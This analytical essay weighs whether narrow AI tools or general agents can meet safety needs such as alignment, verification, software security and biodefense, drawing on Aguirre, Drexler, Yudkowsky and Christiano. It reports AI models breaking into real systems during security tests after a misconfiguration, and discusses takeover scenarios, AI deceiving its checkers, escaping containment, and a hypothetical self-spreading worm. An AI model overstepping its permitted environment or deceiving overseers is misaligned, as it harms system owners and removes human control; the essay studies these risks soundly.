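# Whether Narrow AI Systems Could Meet Strategic Safety Needs

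## Narrow systems, general agents and the safety problems at issue

Several companies are trying to build general AI, loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and some of their leaders give safety as one of the reasons. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, put an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals. Part of their case concerns alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. To make enough progress on it, they write, "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us."

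A critic might answer that a theorem prover and a bug finder would be enough. A theorem prover is a program that constructs mathematical proofs, including proofs that software behaves as it should. A bug finder looks for flaws that an attacker, or an AI system acting against its owners, could use to break in. Neither has to be good at anything else. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues along these lines in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would have the US government fund AI tools that recode existing software into verifiably secure form, and methods of proving that an AI system has a working off-switch, instead of a crash program to build general AI. Under his proposal, medical researchers and physicists would also get powerful tools but would continue to do the science themselves.

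### A narrow job and a narrow model

"Narrow" has two meanings in this argument, and much of the evidence supports different conclusions depending on which one a writer has in mind.

A narrow model is an AI model trained for one domain, with little ability outside it. Aguirre's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go but can do nothing else.

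Bounded use means giving a general model a single task and restricting it to that task through its instructions, tools and permissions, while its abilities stay broad. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a security tool, since renamed Codex Security, that uses the general language model GPT-5 in this way. Aardvark reads a whole codebase and writes a threat model, an account of what the software has to protect. It then checks each new code change against the threat model. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated test environment and attaches a proposed fix for a human to review.

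A general agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps in many kinds of task. The coding agents described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are close to general agents. The company's researchers use them to write code, monitor training runs, analyze experiments and troubleshoot computing infrastructure. By mid-August 2026, the agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization.

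Aardvark does only security work, but unlike AlphaGo it runs on a general model. That model, GPT-5, also answered health questions and drafted letters for ChatGPT users, and it kept those abilities when OpenAI applied it to code. The same is true of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used it to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container, a software enclosure with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and then either reported nothing or produced a bug report with a working demonstration. To spread the search, the researchers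 had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a bug, and assigned different copies of the model to different files. A final copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

Exploiting software flaws is a very narrow task, but Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do it. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also reports large gains on many other benchmarks.

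The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of system are harmless for different reasons. AlphaGo cannot break into a hospital's computers because it has no relevant ability. Mythos Preview cannot do so either when it runs in a container with no way out, but that safety depends on the container. In four incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as offline simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

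This also affects what the evidence can prove. In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark identified 92 percent of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of reference code. That is good evidence that a tool with a narrow job can be useful, but no evidence that anyone could have built it without first training GPT-5. Anyone who wants laboratories not to build more general models therefore has to either show what narrow models can do, or accept the general models that already exist and argue for limiting their use.

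One can keep the distinction between narrow systems and general agents while accepting much of the criticism of the word "general." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, questions whether humans themselves are general and argues that artificial general intelligence is a flawed concept for describing where AI is going. The range of tasks a system can do and the range its operators let it attempt are both matters of degree, and the two can differ widely. Mythos Preview in its container already plans over many steps. It falls short of a general agent only because every step serves the same kind of task, and an operator could change that in an afternoon with a new prompt and broader permissions.

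### Five strategic safety needs

A strategic safety need is a problem whose solution, people argue, will decide whether advanced AI goes well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists many such problems in an essay on using AI labor for safety. Most of the dispute is about five of them, lightly regrouped here.

Alignment is at the top of most lists of safety problems. Solving it would require training methods that still work on systems more capable than the people supervising them, and a way to tell from evidence whether those methods have worked.

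Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers can already do this for quite short programs and simple properties, as Aguirre acknowledges in Keep The Future Human. Solving formal verification in general would therefore involve specifications that capture what people care about, and much longer proofs.

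Software security requires defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI counted over 40,000 new vulnerabilities added to the standard public catalog in 2024. Repair can lag far behind discovery. When Carlini and colleagues published, over 99 percent of the flaws they had found with Mythos Preview still had no patch.

Defending against an engineered pathogen would require detecting it early, through cheap diagnostics and disease surveillance, and then deploying protective equipment, vaccines and perhaps germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in time to stop the spread. Much of this work is manufacturing and logistics, which better software can speed up but not replace.

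To make sound decisions about governing AI, companies and governments would need forecasts and risk assessments good enough to judge when to hold back. They would also need agreements that rivals can verify, since a promise to pause is of little use if nobody can tell whether the other side has kept it.

### How safety became a reason to build general AI

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) laid out a plan in which models would do more and more of the alignment research while human researchers shifted to reviewing it. OpenAI believed that evaluating this research is substantially easier than producing it. The plan required only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, which OpenAI expected to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. Among the plan's limitations, OpenAI acknowledged that the least capable models able to help might already be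 too dangerous if not properly aligned.

The difficulty is the phrase "relevant domains". Alignment researchers write code, design experiments, interpret ambiguous results and argue about what would count as success. A system that did all of this at human level would be narrow only compared with one that is good at everything.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) left out the qualifier. It announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. At the time, developers aligned their models largely by having people rate the outputs, but people cannot reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than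 they are. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

That leaves the problem of trusting the first automated researcher. OpenAI proposed to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. To succeed, it would also need evidence that convinced the wider machine learning and safety community. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike described a gradual handover in which researchers would pass one task after another to AI until it did 99 percent or more of them.

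The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI was folding the group into its other research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work, who said that the team of about 25 never received anything near the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team did publish an experiment in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but by one source's account the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The end of Superalignment is therefore evidence about how a company under commercial pressure treats a safety promise, but almost no evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, because OpenAI never ran the plan at the scale it had announced.

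Work toward this aim continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, where his group studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI widened its goal to automating AI research more generally. In September 2026, it reported that it had reached the stage of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs considerable direction, and a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI plans to follow it by March 2028 with a full automated AI researcher, which according to Fortune (2026) would set its own research questions.

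In 2023, OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, a specialist with broad skills whose purpose was safety. It now plans to build an automated AI researcher that can advance AI in general, and argues that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

The other argument for generality is defense. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the strongest reason he sees for training much smarter models soon is the need to protect the world from other AI. He has in mind agents that can break into all but the most secure computer systems, agents that pursue their own objectives, and pathogens designed with AI's help. He also considers how models generalize from their training to be the central problem of alignment, and thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of it any time soon without help from more powerful AI. The choice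 between narrow and general also affects how a company spends its research budget. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics in particular, but the company does not prioritize this because automated alignment research and AI that improves AI seem more urgent.

He does not conclude that laboratories should race. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he warns against using the need for defenses as an excuse for recklessness. Critics of the Superalignment plan had suspected it of providing such an excuse, arguing that a company that must build general AI to protect everyone from general AI will always have a reason to continue.

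### Two questions and three positions

One question is whether narrow models, or general models in bounded use, can do each of the five jobs. The answer will vary with the job, and above all with how easily and reliably someone can check the result. A separate question is whether a safety strategy can rely on such tools without general agents. Even if the theorem prover and the bug finder worked perfectly, the strategy could fail because another developer built a dangerous general agent anyway or because the owners of vulnerable software never installed the repairs. It could also succeed with mediocre tools if governments delayed the most dangerous systems for long enough.

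People who have thought about both questions fall roughly into three camps. Some, including Aguirre in Keep The Future Human, think narrow tools directed by people can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI, including security, and that general AI should wait until someone can guarantee its safety. Others think safe tools are too weak, because a system limited enough to trust could not perform what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Carlsmith, in the third camp, would use general models for defense first. The most advanced systems would work on alignment, security and the other needs during whatever period they are capable enough to help a great deal but not yet capable enough to take control from humanity.

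## The case that narrow tools are enough

People who think narrow tools are enough start from a claim about which AI systems are dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. High autonomy means acting without much human input, high generality means being able to take on many kinds of task, including some the system was never trained for, and high intelligence means doing intellectual work well. When he wrote, only humans combined all three. A machine that did so could replace people outright, and he doubts that anyone could control it.

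A system that lacks one of these properties is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts on its own but does only one thing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but biologists decide what to do with its predictions. Aguirre compares such systems to a chainsaw, which can maim a careless user, and general AI to a pet tiger.

He also thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train; by his figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Cures for many diseases would probably arrive later than general AI could deliver them, which he counts as a real drawback. But society can still build general AI once somebody knows how to make it safe, and may not get a second attempt if it does so too early. On this view, narrow tools should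 be compared with the superintelligence that companies could build before anyone has solved alignment, not with one that does what people want, which would easily outdo any collection of tools.

A narrow model, such as one that predicts protein shapes, needs no picture of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for concluding that it should gather resources or avoid being switched off. If it does harm, some person chose the problem or used the answer, and societies have long experience of controlling people. This argument does not apply to a general model in a container, because that model was trained on a great deal of text about computers, passwords and AI.

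Much of what Aguirre wants to keep is general. His "Tool AI" includes general models of roughly human ability, provided people can guarantee their control over them. He suggests a hybrid model, with half of a fixed amount of computing used for general training and half for training in a single field. He would also let developers combine several models with ordinary software, so that only the whole system is both general and highly capable, and people can monitor the parts. His case therefore depends on bounded use at least as much as on narrow programs like AlphaFold.

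### What Aguirre would permit, restrict and forbid

Aguirre's rules get stricter the more of the three properties a system has. He adds two caps on computation that apply to every system. Both limit floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs when it trains or runs a model. The caps start at 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP per second while the model runs. As of March 2025, no model had used 10^27 FLOP in training.

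| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one (AlphaFold, GPT-4, a self-driving car) | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Strong in two (MuZero, a game-playing program that learns many games) | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
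| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Over either computation cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented, evidence-based argument that the risk of serious harm is below an agreed level. Aguirre would make exceptions for dangerous subjects. An expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than the table implies, even if it is narrow and only answers questions.

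Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long, complex tasks without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Claude Mythos Preview probably belongs in the "all three" row by that test, even when it runs in a container looking for bugs, because an operator could take it out. So do the coding agents at OpenAI. Aguirre wrote as though governments could act before such systems existed. A government that adopted his rules now would have to apply them to systems already in use, and he warns that capabilities are exceedingly difficult to roll back once they have spread.

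Regulation is slow, so he would begin with liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, whether or not the victim could prove fault, much like people who handle explosives or keep wild animals. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably controllable, or trained and run on less than a tenth of the computation the cap allows. This would give companies a financial reason to sell tools instead of agents.

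The caps would rely on hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre would have chips carry a cryptographic key and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a license. Regulators could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message, since no signal travels faster than light. The United States would first pause training above the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. Licensing would come next, then a treaty with China and other chip-making countries, and an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers could not get around the cap by using a giant model to train a small one, because the small model's total would include the giant model's computation.

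### General results from bounded services

Drexler (2019) goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that even superhuman ability across every field does not require a general agent. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task with limited resources and time. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. The collection as a whole is general because, when a client wants something that no existing service offers, the development services design, train and test one that does.

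Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still only turn one text into another. Training it harder for that job would make it spend its computation only on the job, leaving it, in his words, "no spare time to daydream about world domination." He makes a similar argument about medical research. Cancer research consists of modeling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients. People could assign separate systems to these tasks, with doctors and regulators overseeing the ones that affect patients, rather than tell a single superintelligent agent to cure cancer and worry that it will kidnap test subjects.

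AI research is a set of tasks, so AI could speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself. Developers could test each product and release it in a fixed form. They could also have independent systems propose competing designs and criticize each other's work, which would make it harder for any one system to deceive its users.

Many of Drexler's services are bounded but not narrow, since the translator knows a great deal about the world. Companies went further in this direction than he expected in 2019, building general language models first and then turning them into services with instructions and extra training, as OpenAI did when it made Aardvark from GPT-5. The result still looks like a collection of services to users, but it no longer has the protection that narrow ability gives.

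### With a ban and without one

Aguirre's plan postpones the hardest of the five strategic safety needs, because nobody has to work out how to align an AI system more capable than its supervisors if nobody builds one. Drexler gives similar advice: "Until general value-alignment problems are solved, it would be wise to avoid them." Developers would still have to keep existing kinds of models in line. Aguirre thinks current training methods do this surprisingly well, because the models understand what people want but are not yet clever enough to plan elaborate deceptions. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests suggest, however, that models can do damage without elaborate deception if the environments meant to contain them are not secure.

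The tools would then have to counter human attackers with weaker AI, a smaller but still serious problem. As Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out, a malicious expert who wants to make a new bioweapon needs only a model that is very good at biology. Large-scale cyberattacks do not require general AI either. A ban on general agents would leave both threats in place, but it would limit the AI available to attackers as well as defenders, and defenders could plan for opponents no faster or more capable than the best people and tools of the day.

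The claim that tools are enough given an enforced ban is fairly modest, because the tools would not have to stop a superintelligence. They would have to make software and public health robust against threats from people, and help governments monitor the ban.

The claim that tools are enough without a ban is much stronger, and its most serious defender is Drexler. He admits that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build them "unless actively prevented." He proposes preparing before dangerous agents appear by having AI services design attacks and defenses against each other in simulation, with far more resources given to the defending side. Governments would then deploy the defenses that survived. He argues that superintelligence alone would give an agent no great advantage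 in a world that already had superintelligent security services.

This version depends on the security services being developed first and deployed in time. It also needs more state power than the phrase "without a ban" suggests. Drexler's services include surveillance good enough to put an upper limit on what any untrusted party could physically do, and measures to stop it from doing more. People could build agents, but someone would have to police what those agents could obtain. Yudkowsky objects that any system strong enough for such work would no longer be safe.

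### Why tools might not stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a society in which people direct excellent tools is an unstable arrangement, because agents will beat tools at both making money and learning.

The economic argument is that the incentive to remove people from a process grows as the AI gets faster, because the person accounts for more of the delay. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. Or suppose an AI system spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking the result. Skipping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the AI needs only six minutes, skipping the check makes the whole job eleven times as fast.

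The human checker may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess," where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the human picked among them. According to Branwen, from around 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

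His argument about learning is that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. It should often do better, because it can pick which data to learn from and test its own ideas. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself.

The AlphaGo example is not enough to support Branwen's argument. The program learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and it remained as narrow as before, which Aguirre would allow. The example undermines the idea that the best tools will be passive systems that never act, even during training, but it gives no reason to think those tools must be general.

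The economic argument is harder to answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more like agents because customers want them to, and that training AIs to be more effective makes them more driven, whatever the developers intend. The companies' behavior since 2016, including OpenAI's use of coding agents in its own research, fits Branwen's prediction well.

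Drexler's reply works best for large decisions. Missile defense may require decisions too fast for people to make, but a national strategy takes years to carry out, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a leader several excellent options. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the choice for themselves. He also argues that checking is part of the service in many applications, since a design isn't finished until the client approves it. However, most of the work at issue here, such as patching software or running hundreds of experiments a day, falls between missile defense and national strategy. A company that insists on human approval for every step of this work will be slower than one that does not.

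Aguirre replies that strict liability would make an unsupervised general agent expensive to own, just as it already makes explosives expensive to store. Branwen grants that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. If so, narrow tools need to be backed by a law that discourages the use of agents, and its penalties have to grow with the advantage of breaking it.

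### Who would enforce the ban

A verified program can prove that a chip reports its computation accurately, but it cannot make a government revoke a profitable company's license. Aguirre calls political and social will the key missing ingredient, and expects that it might take a serious AI-caused disaster to create it.

Even with political will, the caps would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models followed the same trend, then after five years a developer could match a 10^27 FLOP model with about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which his plan requires only registration. An international agency could lower the cap, but as hardware became cheaper and faster, it would also have to control smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips.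 His assurance that the plan would burden only a handful of large companies would therefore become less plausible each year.

Critics of any such ban add that it has to work everywhere. If it is meant to last a century, one determined group could defeat it, and the surveillance needed to find every such group might itself be terrible. Aguirre wants the ban to give people time to decide later, with better science, whether to build general AI at all, and he does not claim it could last a century. This is a reasonable answer, but if the caps will eventually fail, researchers have to make real progress on aligning stronger systems while the caps hold, using only the tools the caps allow.

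### What would count against the view

Aguirre's case would be hurt most if, under an enforced ban, a developer could build a dangerous general agent well below the caps, because the ban would then permit what it was meant to prevent. It would be hurt nearly as much if the best defensive tools needed models above the caps. Mythos Preview is some evidence that they do in software security, because its skill at exploiting flaws came from general improvements. But Anthropic did not compare it with a narrow model built on a similar budget, and a narrow model that came close would help Aguirre's case considerably. Liability would also have failed as a substitute for regulation if companies facing it still removed human review from their most powerful systems.

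Drexler's version without a ban depends on someone deploying strong security services before capable general agents spread. So far, events have not favored that order. Agents that are close to general are already in use inside OpenAI, while nearly all the flaws found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues published.

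## The case that safe tools are too weak

Aguirre and Drexler both think that tools too limited to be dangerous can still be strong enough to matter. Yudkowsky denies this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where he works. Five of his points, slightly rearranged, make an argument with four premises:

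1. A system too weak to be dangerous does not stop other developers from building stronger ones, and one of them eventually will.
2. Someone therefore has to stop all of them, which takes a pivotal act.
3. An act that strong requires very powerful thinking, and no AI capable of it is safe merely because it is weak.
4. Developers cannot avoid the danger by training only the skill they need, because skills carry over to other tasks. Nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but unable to drive blue ones.

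If all four are true, whoever performs the act will be running a system that could kill everyone, and its safety will depend entirely on how well they designed it. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers keep it stable. He argues that a system as weak as a sponge would be safe, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

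His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the chips that developers use to train and run large AI models. He uses it to gauge the power needed and does not propose that anyone do it. An AI would have to send tiny machines all over the world to hunt down the chips. He thinks this would be needlessly hard to make safe, but that the example only mildly overstates what stopping every other developer would take. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many fail because the system they describe is either too weak to do it or too powerful for the proposal to align.

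The third premise rests on a dilemma about using a safe tool to stop every dangerous AI project. Yudkowsky argues that people haven't already stopped these projects because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they need an AI that can work out things they cannot. But then they can't check its plan, because they don't know enough to foresee all the effects. An AI whose plan they understood completely would have to be weaker than they are in the relevant field.

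The dilemma leaves out work that people understand but cannot afford. A security engineer can follow a bug report from Mythos Preview, yet few companies could pay engineers to search all their software that closely. A tool that makes such work cheap lets people do more, and they can still follow everything it does. The dilemma also leaves out actions that people could take but have not agreed on. For example, governments could close the factories that make AI chips without any help from AI, but they have not agreed to do so.

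### How long the leader has

The first premise is hard to dispute as worded, since AlphaFold, for example, has not prevented anyone from training a language model. The dispute is about time. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, because chips are widely available and better algorithms keep spreading.

In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the list but finds this the least convincing part. He says the leader might have a much more competent team, or an insight that others take years to rediscover. Yudkowsky partly assumes that thieves will steal the leader's code, but Mowshowitz doubts they would know what to take or how to use it. He still thinks there is some time limit. A longer one would give the makers of weak tools more time to do some good, but it would not enable those tools to stop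 anyone.

### One act or many contributions

The best-known reply to the second premise is by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, but he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could help without any single contribution having to save the world. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities, such as badly secured computers, that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

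Christiano also thinks the kind of act Yudkowsky has in mind is politically naive. A laboratory powerful enough to destroy everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano admits that getting countries to hold back through ordinary politics would be an unusual success, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

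Some arithmetic shows where the two views differ. If, for illustration, each year brings a 10 percent chance that somebody builds an AI that destroys the world, humanity has a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty years. Tools and policies that cut the yearly risk to 5 percent would triple that chance to 36 percent, and cutting the risk to 2.5 percent would raise it to 60 percent. Many small measures could produce these large gains. But at 2.5 percent a year, humanity has only an 8 percent chance of lasting a century, so the risk eventually has to fall almost to zero. Of the contributions Christiano lists, alignment research looks the most likely to achieve that, if it leads to methods that every developer adopts. His reply therefore depends heavily on whether AI can help with alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use.

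The philosopher William MacAskill also favors many partial measures. In a passage quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he suggests a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 1 to 40 percent and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. Partial measures might well be enough if the risk is near 1 percent, but if it is near 40 percent they would leave a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

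Other critics want to drop the term "pivotal act" because it sorts actions into those that save the world and those that are worthless. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of protection, each of which keeps some failures from spreading, and rarely by one heroic intervention. Defenders of the term answer that people who propose many helpful measures often don't say how the danger would end. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests "AI defense system" as a compromise term, which leaves open what the defense looks like. Such a system need not rely on a single act, but it would still need an aligned AI capable enough to take part, so the third premise, the one that counts against tools, remains.

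### The search for a weak pivotal act

Yudkowsky says that nobody has found an act that would stop everyone else and that a passively safe AI could perform, because no such act exists. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI*, proposes three tools as counterexamples, each superhuman at one thing. The first builds and controls self-replicating nanotechnology, which its operator could use to take apart every AI laboratory on Earth. The second is a computer worm that adds each infected machine to its own computing power, gets better at infecting others, and eventually controls every computer on the internet. The third is so persuasive that it could convince the whole world to take alignment seriously. The post rates the first as very unlikely and the other two as moderately likely.

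The commenters were not persuaded. One argued that all three are superintelligent general systems, whatever the author calls them, because each has to handle a wide range of problems in the physical world while pursuing a goal. Another doubted that anyone could finish such a specialist before someone else built a general system too strong for it to stop. The specialist would also need good values, or it might kill its operator along with everyone else. The author largely conceded these points.

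These objections are strongest against the worm. It would have to find new flaws and outwit security teams trying to stop it, and it would become more capable with every machine it took over, which is what people fear from a general agent. Even if the persuader worked, someone would still have to turn the world's concern into an enforced ban. Yudkowsky had already dismissed a mild version, in which GPT-4 posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, as "cool" but no obstacle to the next developer.

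Three bad proposals do not rule out a good one. Mowshowitz says that if he thought of a workable pivotal act, he would not write about it, and others presumably feel the same, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that none exists. The people who have looked may also share blind spots. He adds that humans can think dangerous thoughts without AI, and might be able to perform such an act on their own.

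Yudkowsky also argues that training is an obstacle. An AI learns a skill by failing at it many times, but it could not fail a thousand times at burning all the GPUs. It would have to learn on safe tasks that are easy to repeat and then succeed at a huge and unfamiliar one. Christiano expects developers to get around this by training systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining them in large projects, with many people involved at first. This is close to Drexler's collection of services. It answers the training argument fairly well, but leaves open whether anyone could check the finished project as well as they could check its parts.

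### How far skills spread

The comparison with red and blue cars is convincing because a car's color has nothing to do with driving it. It is much less convincing for protein shapes and computer hacking, since AlphaFold got very good at predicting protein shapes without learning anything about hacking. How far a skill carries over to other tasks depends on the skill, and Yudkowsky's own institute partly agrees.

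MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes how researchers might use a narrow AI to develop new medicine. A weak model would first read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. The researchers would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so it would learn nothing about human psychology, programming or even the existence of a wider world. They would make it more capable step by step and abandon the project at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks they might get cures for cancer and many diseases of aging before a warning sign appeared.

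This would not work indefinitely. The facts of medicine are, in the note's phrase, "shadows cast by a larger world", and an AI that kept improving at medicine would eventually start to reason about that world. MIRI thinks other subjects, such as computer programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory, would make the AI dangerous sooner. MIRI would trust perhaps ten people at most to run the project, and would prefer that nobody tried it.

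Even so, this concession weakens the fourth premise considerably. If an AI can find cures for cancer while still too narrow to be dangerous, an AI can be both useful and safe for a while, at least in some fields. The list of dangerous subjects also suggests which of the five strategic safety needs are hardest to meet with narrow models. Biological defense can draw largely on medicine, but software security requires programming, and alignment research requires most of the subjects on the list.

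### Useful but unable to deceive

Many people accept that very weak AI systems are useless and very strong ones uncontrollable, but hope for one in between that is capable enough to help and too weak to deceive its users or escape. Carlsmith's plan for using general models on defense relies on such systems being possible.

One version of the idea is to ask an AI in a sealed environment for a textbook on alignment, of the quality that ten of the world's best mathematicians might produce in twenty years. Experts would check the proofs. They could also reset the AI, ask for more textbooks and compare them, since copies with no memory of each other would find it hard to plant the same subtle error in every textbook. The hope is that AI would surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpassed them at deception, because humans evolved to resist manipulation but not to do advanced mathematics.

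There are two good reasons to doubt that an AI could be capable enough to help with alignment but too weak to deceive people. First, people fall for fairly crude deceptions every day. Second, a large part of alignment is probably working out how one agent can build another that does what the first one wants, rather than proving difficult theorems. An AI that understood how to build such an agent would also understand a lot about deception and its own situation. A further worry is that even if this range of capability existed, companies competing to build the most capable model would not stop there.

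Christiano bases his case for the range on gradual progress. He argues that AI systems can propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too. Developments since 2022 support at least the first of these claims. OpenAI's "research intern" is already useful, and humans have not lost control of the world to it. But its success at well-defined tasks is only modest evidence about the open-ended work that the alignment textbook would require.

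### AI as an alignment researcher

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that no AI would be both capable enough to solve alignment and safe enough to trust with it. In their view, a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and an honest one would admit this. An AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and they think nobody should build or trust such a system before someone has solved alignment.

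Their online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, adds that humans could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one, or an honest proposal from a trap. If developers keep rejecting flawed ideas, the AI may produce one too complicated for them to see its flaws. Even if they caught the AI working against them, they might not know how to make it stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field already struggles to tell good plans from bad, even though everyone in it is human and has years to think.

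*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critique of the book, replies that this dismisses the approach too confidently, because there are many possible AIs and many ways to find out what to trust them with, just as people trust each other with some things and not others. Christiano made a related objection to Yudkowsky in 2022, writing that in virtually every domain of research and development, checking a result is "much, much easier" than producing it.

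Alignment may be one of the exceptions, partly because companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving it, so failures in the market will not expose a bad solution in time. Christiano himself agrees with Yudkowsky on this, and he also thinks that researchers often settle disagreements about methods very slowly, by seeing what works. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this makes checking unusually hard. But their argument requires the stronger claim that researchers cannot check even partial results well enough to make progress, and the failure of human experts to agree on a complete solution does not establish that.

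### An argument for a halt

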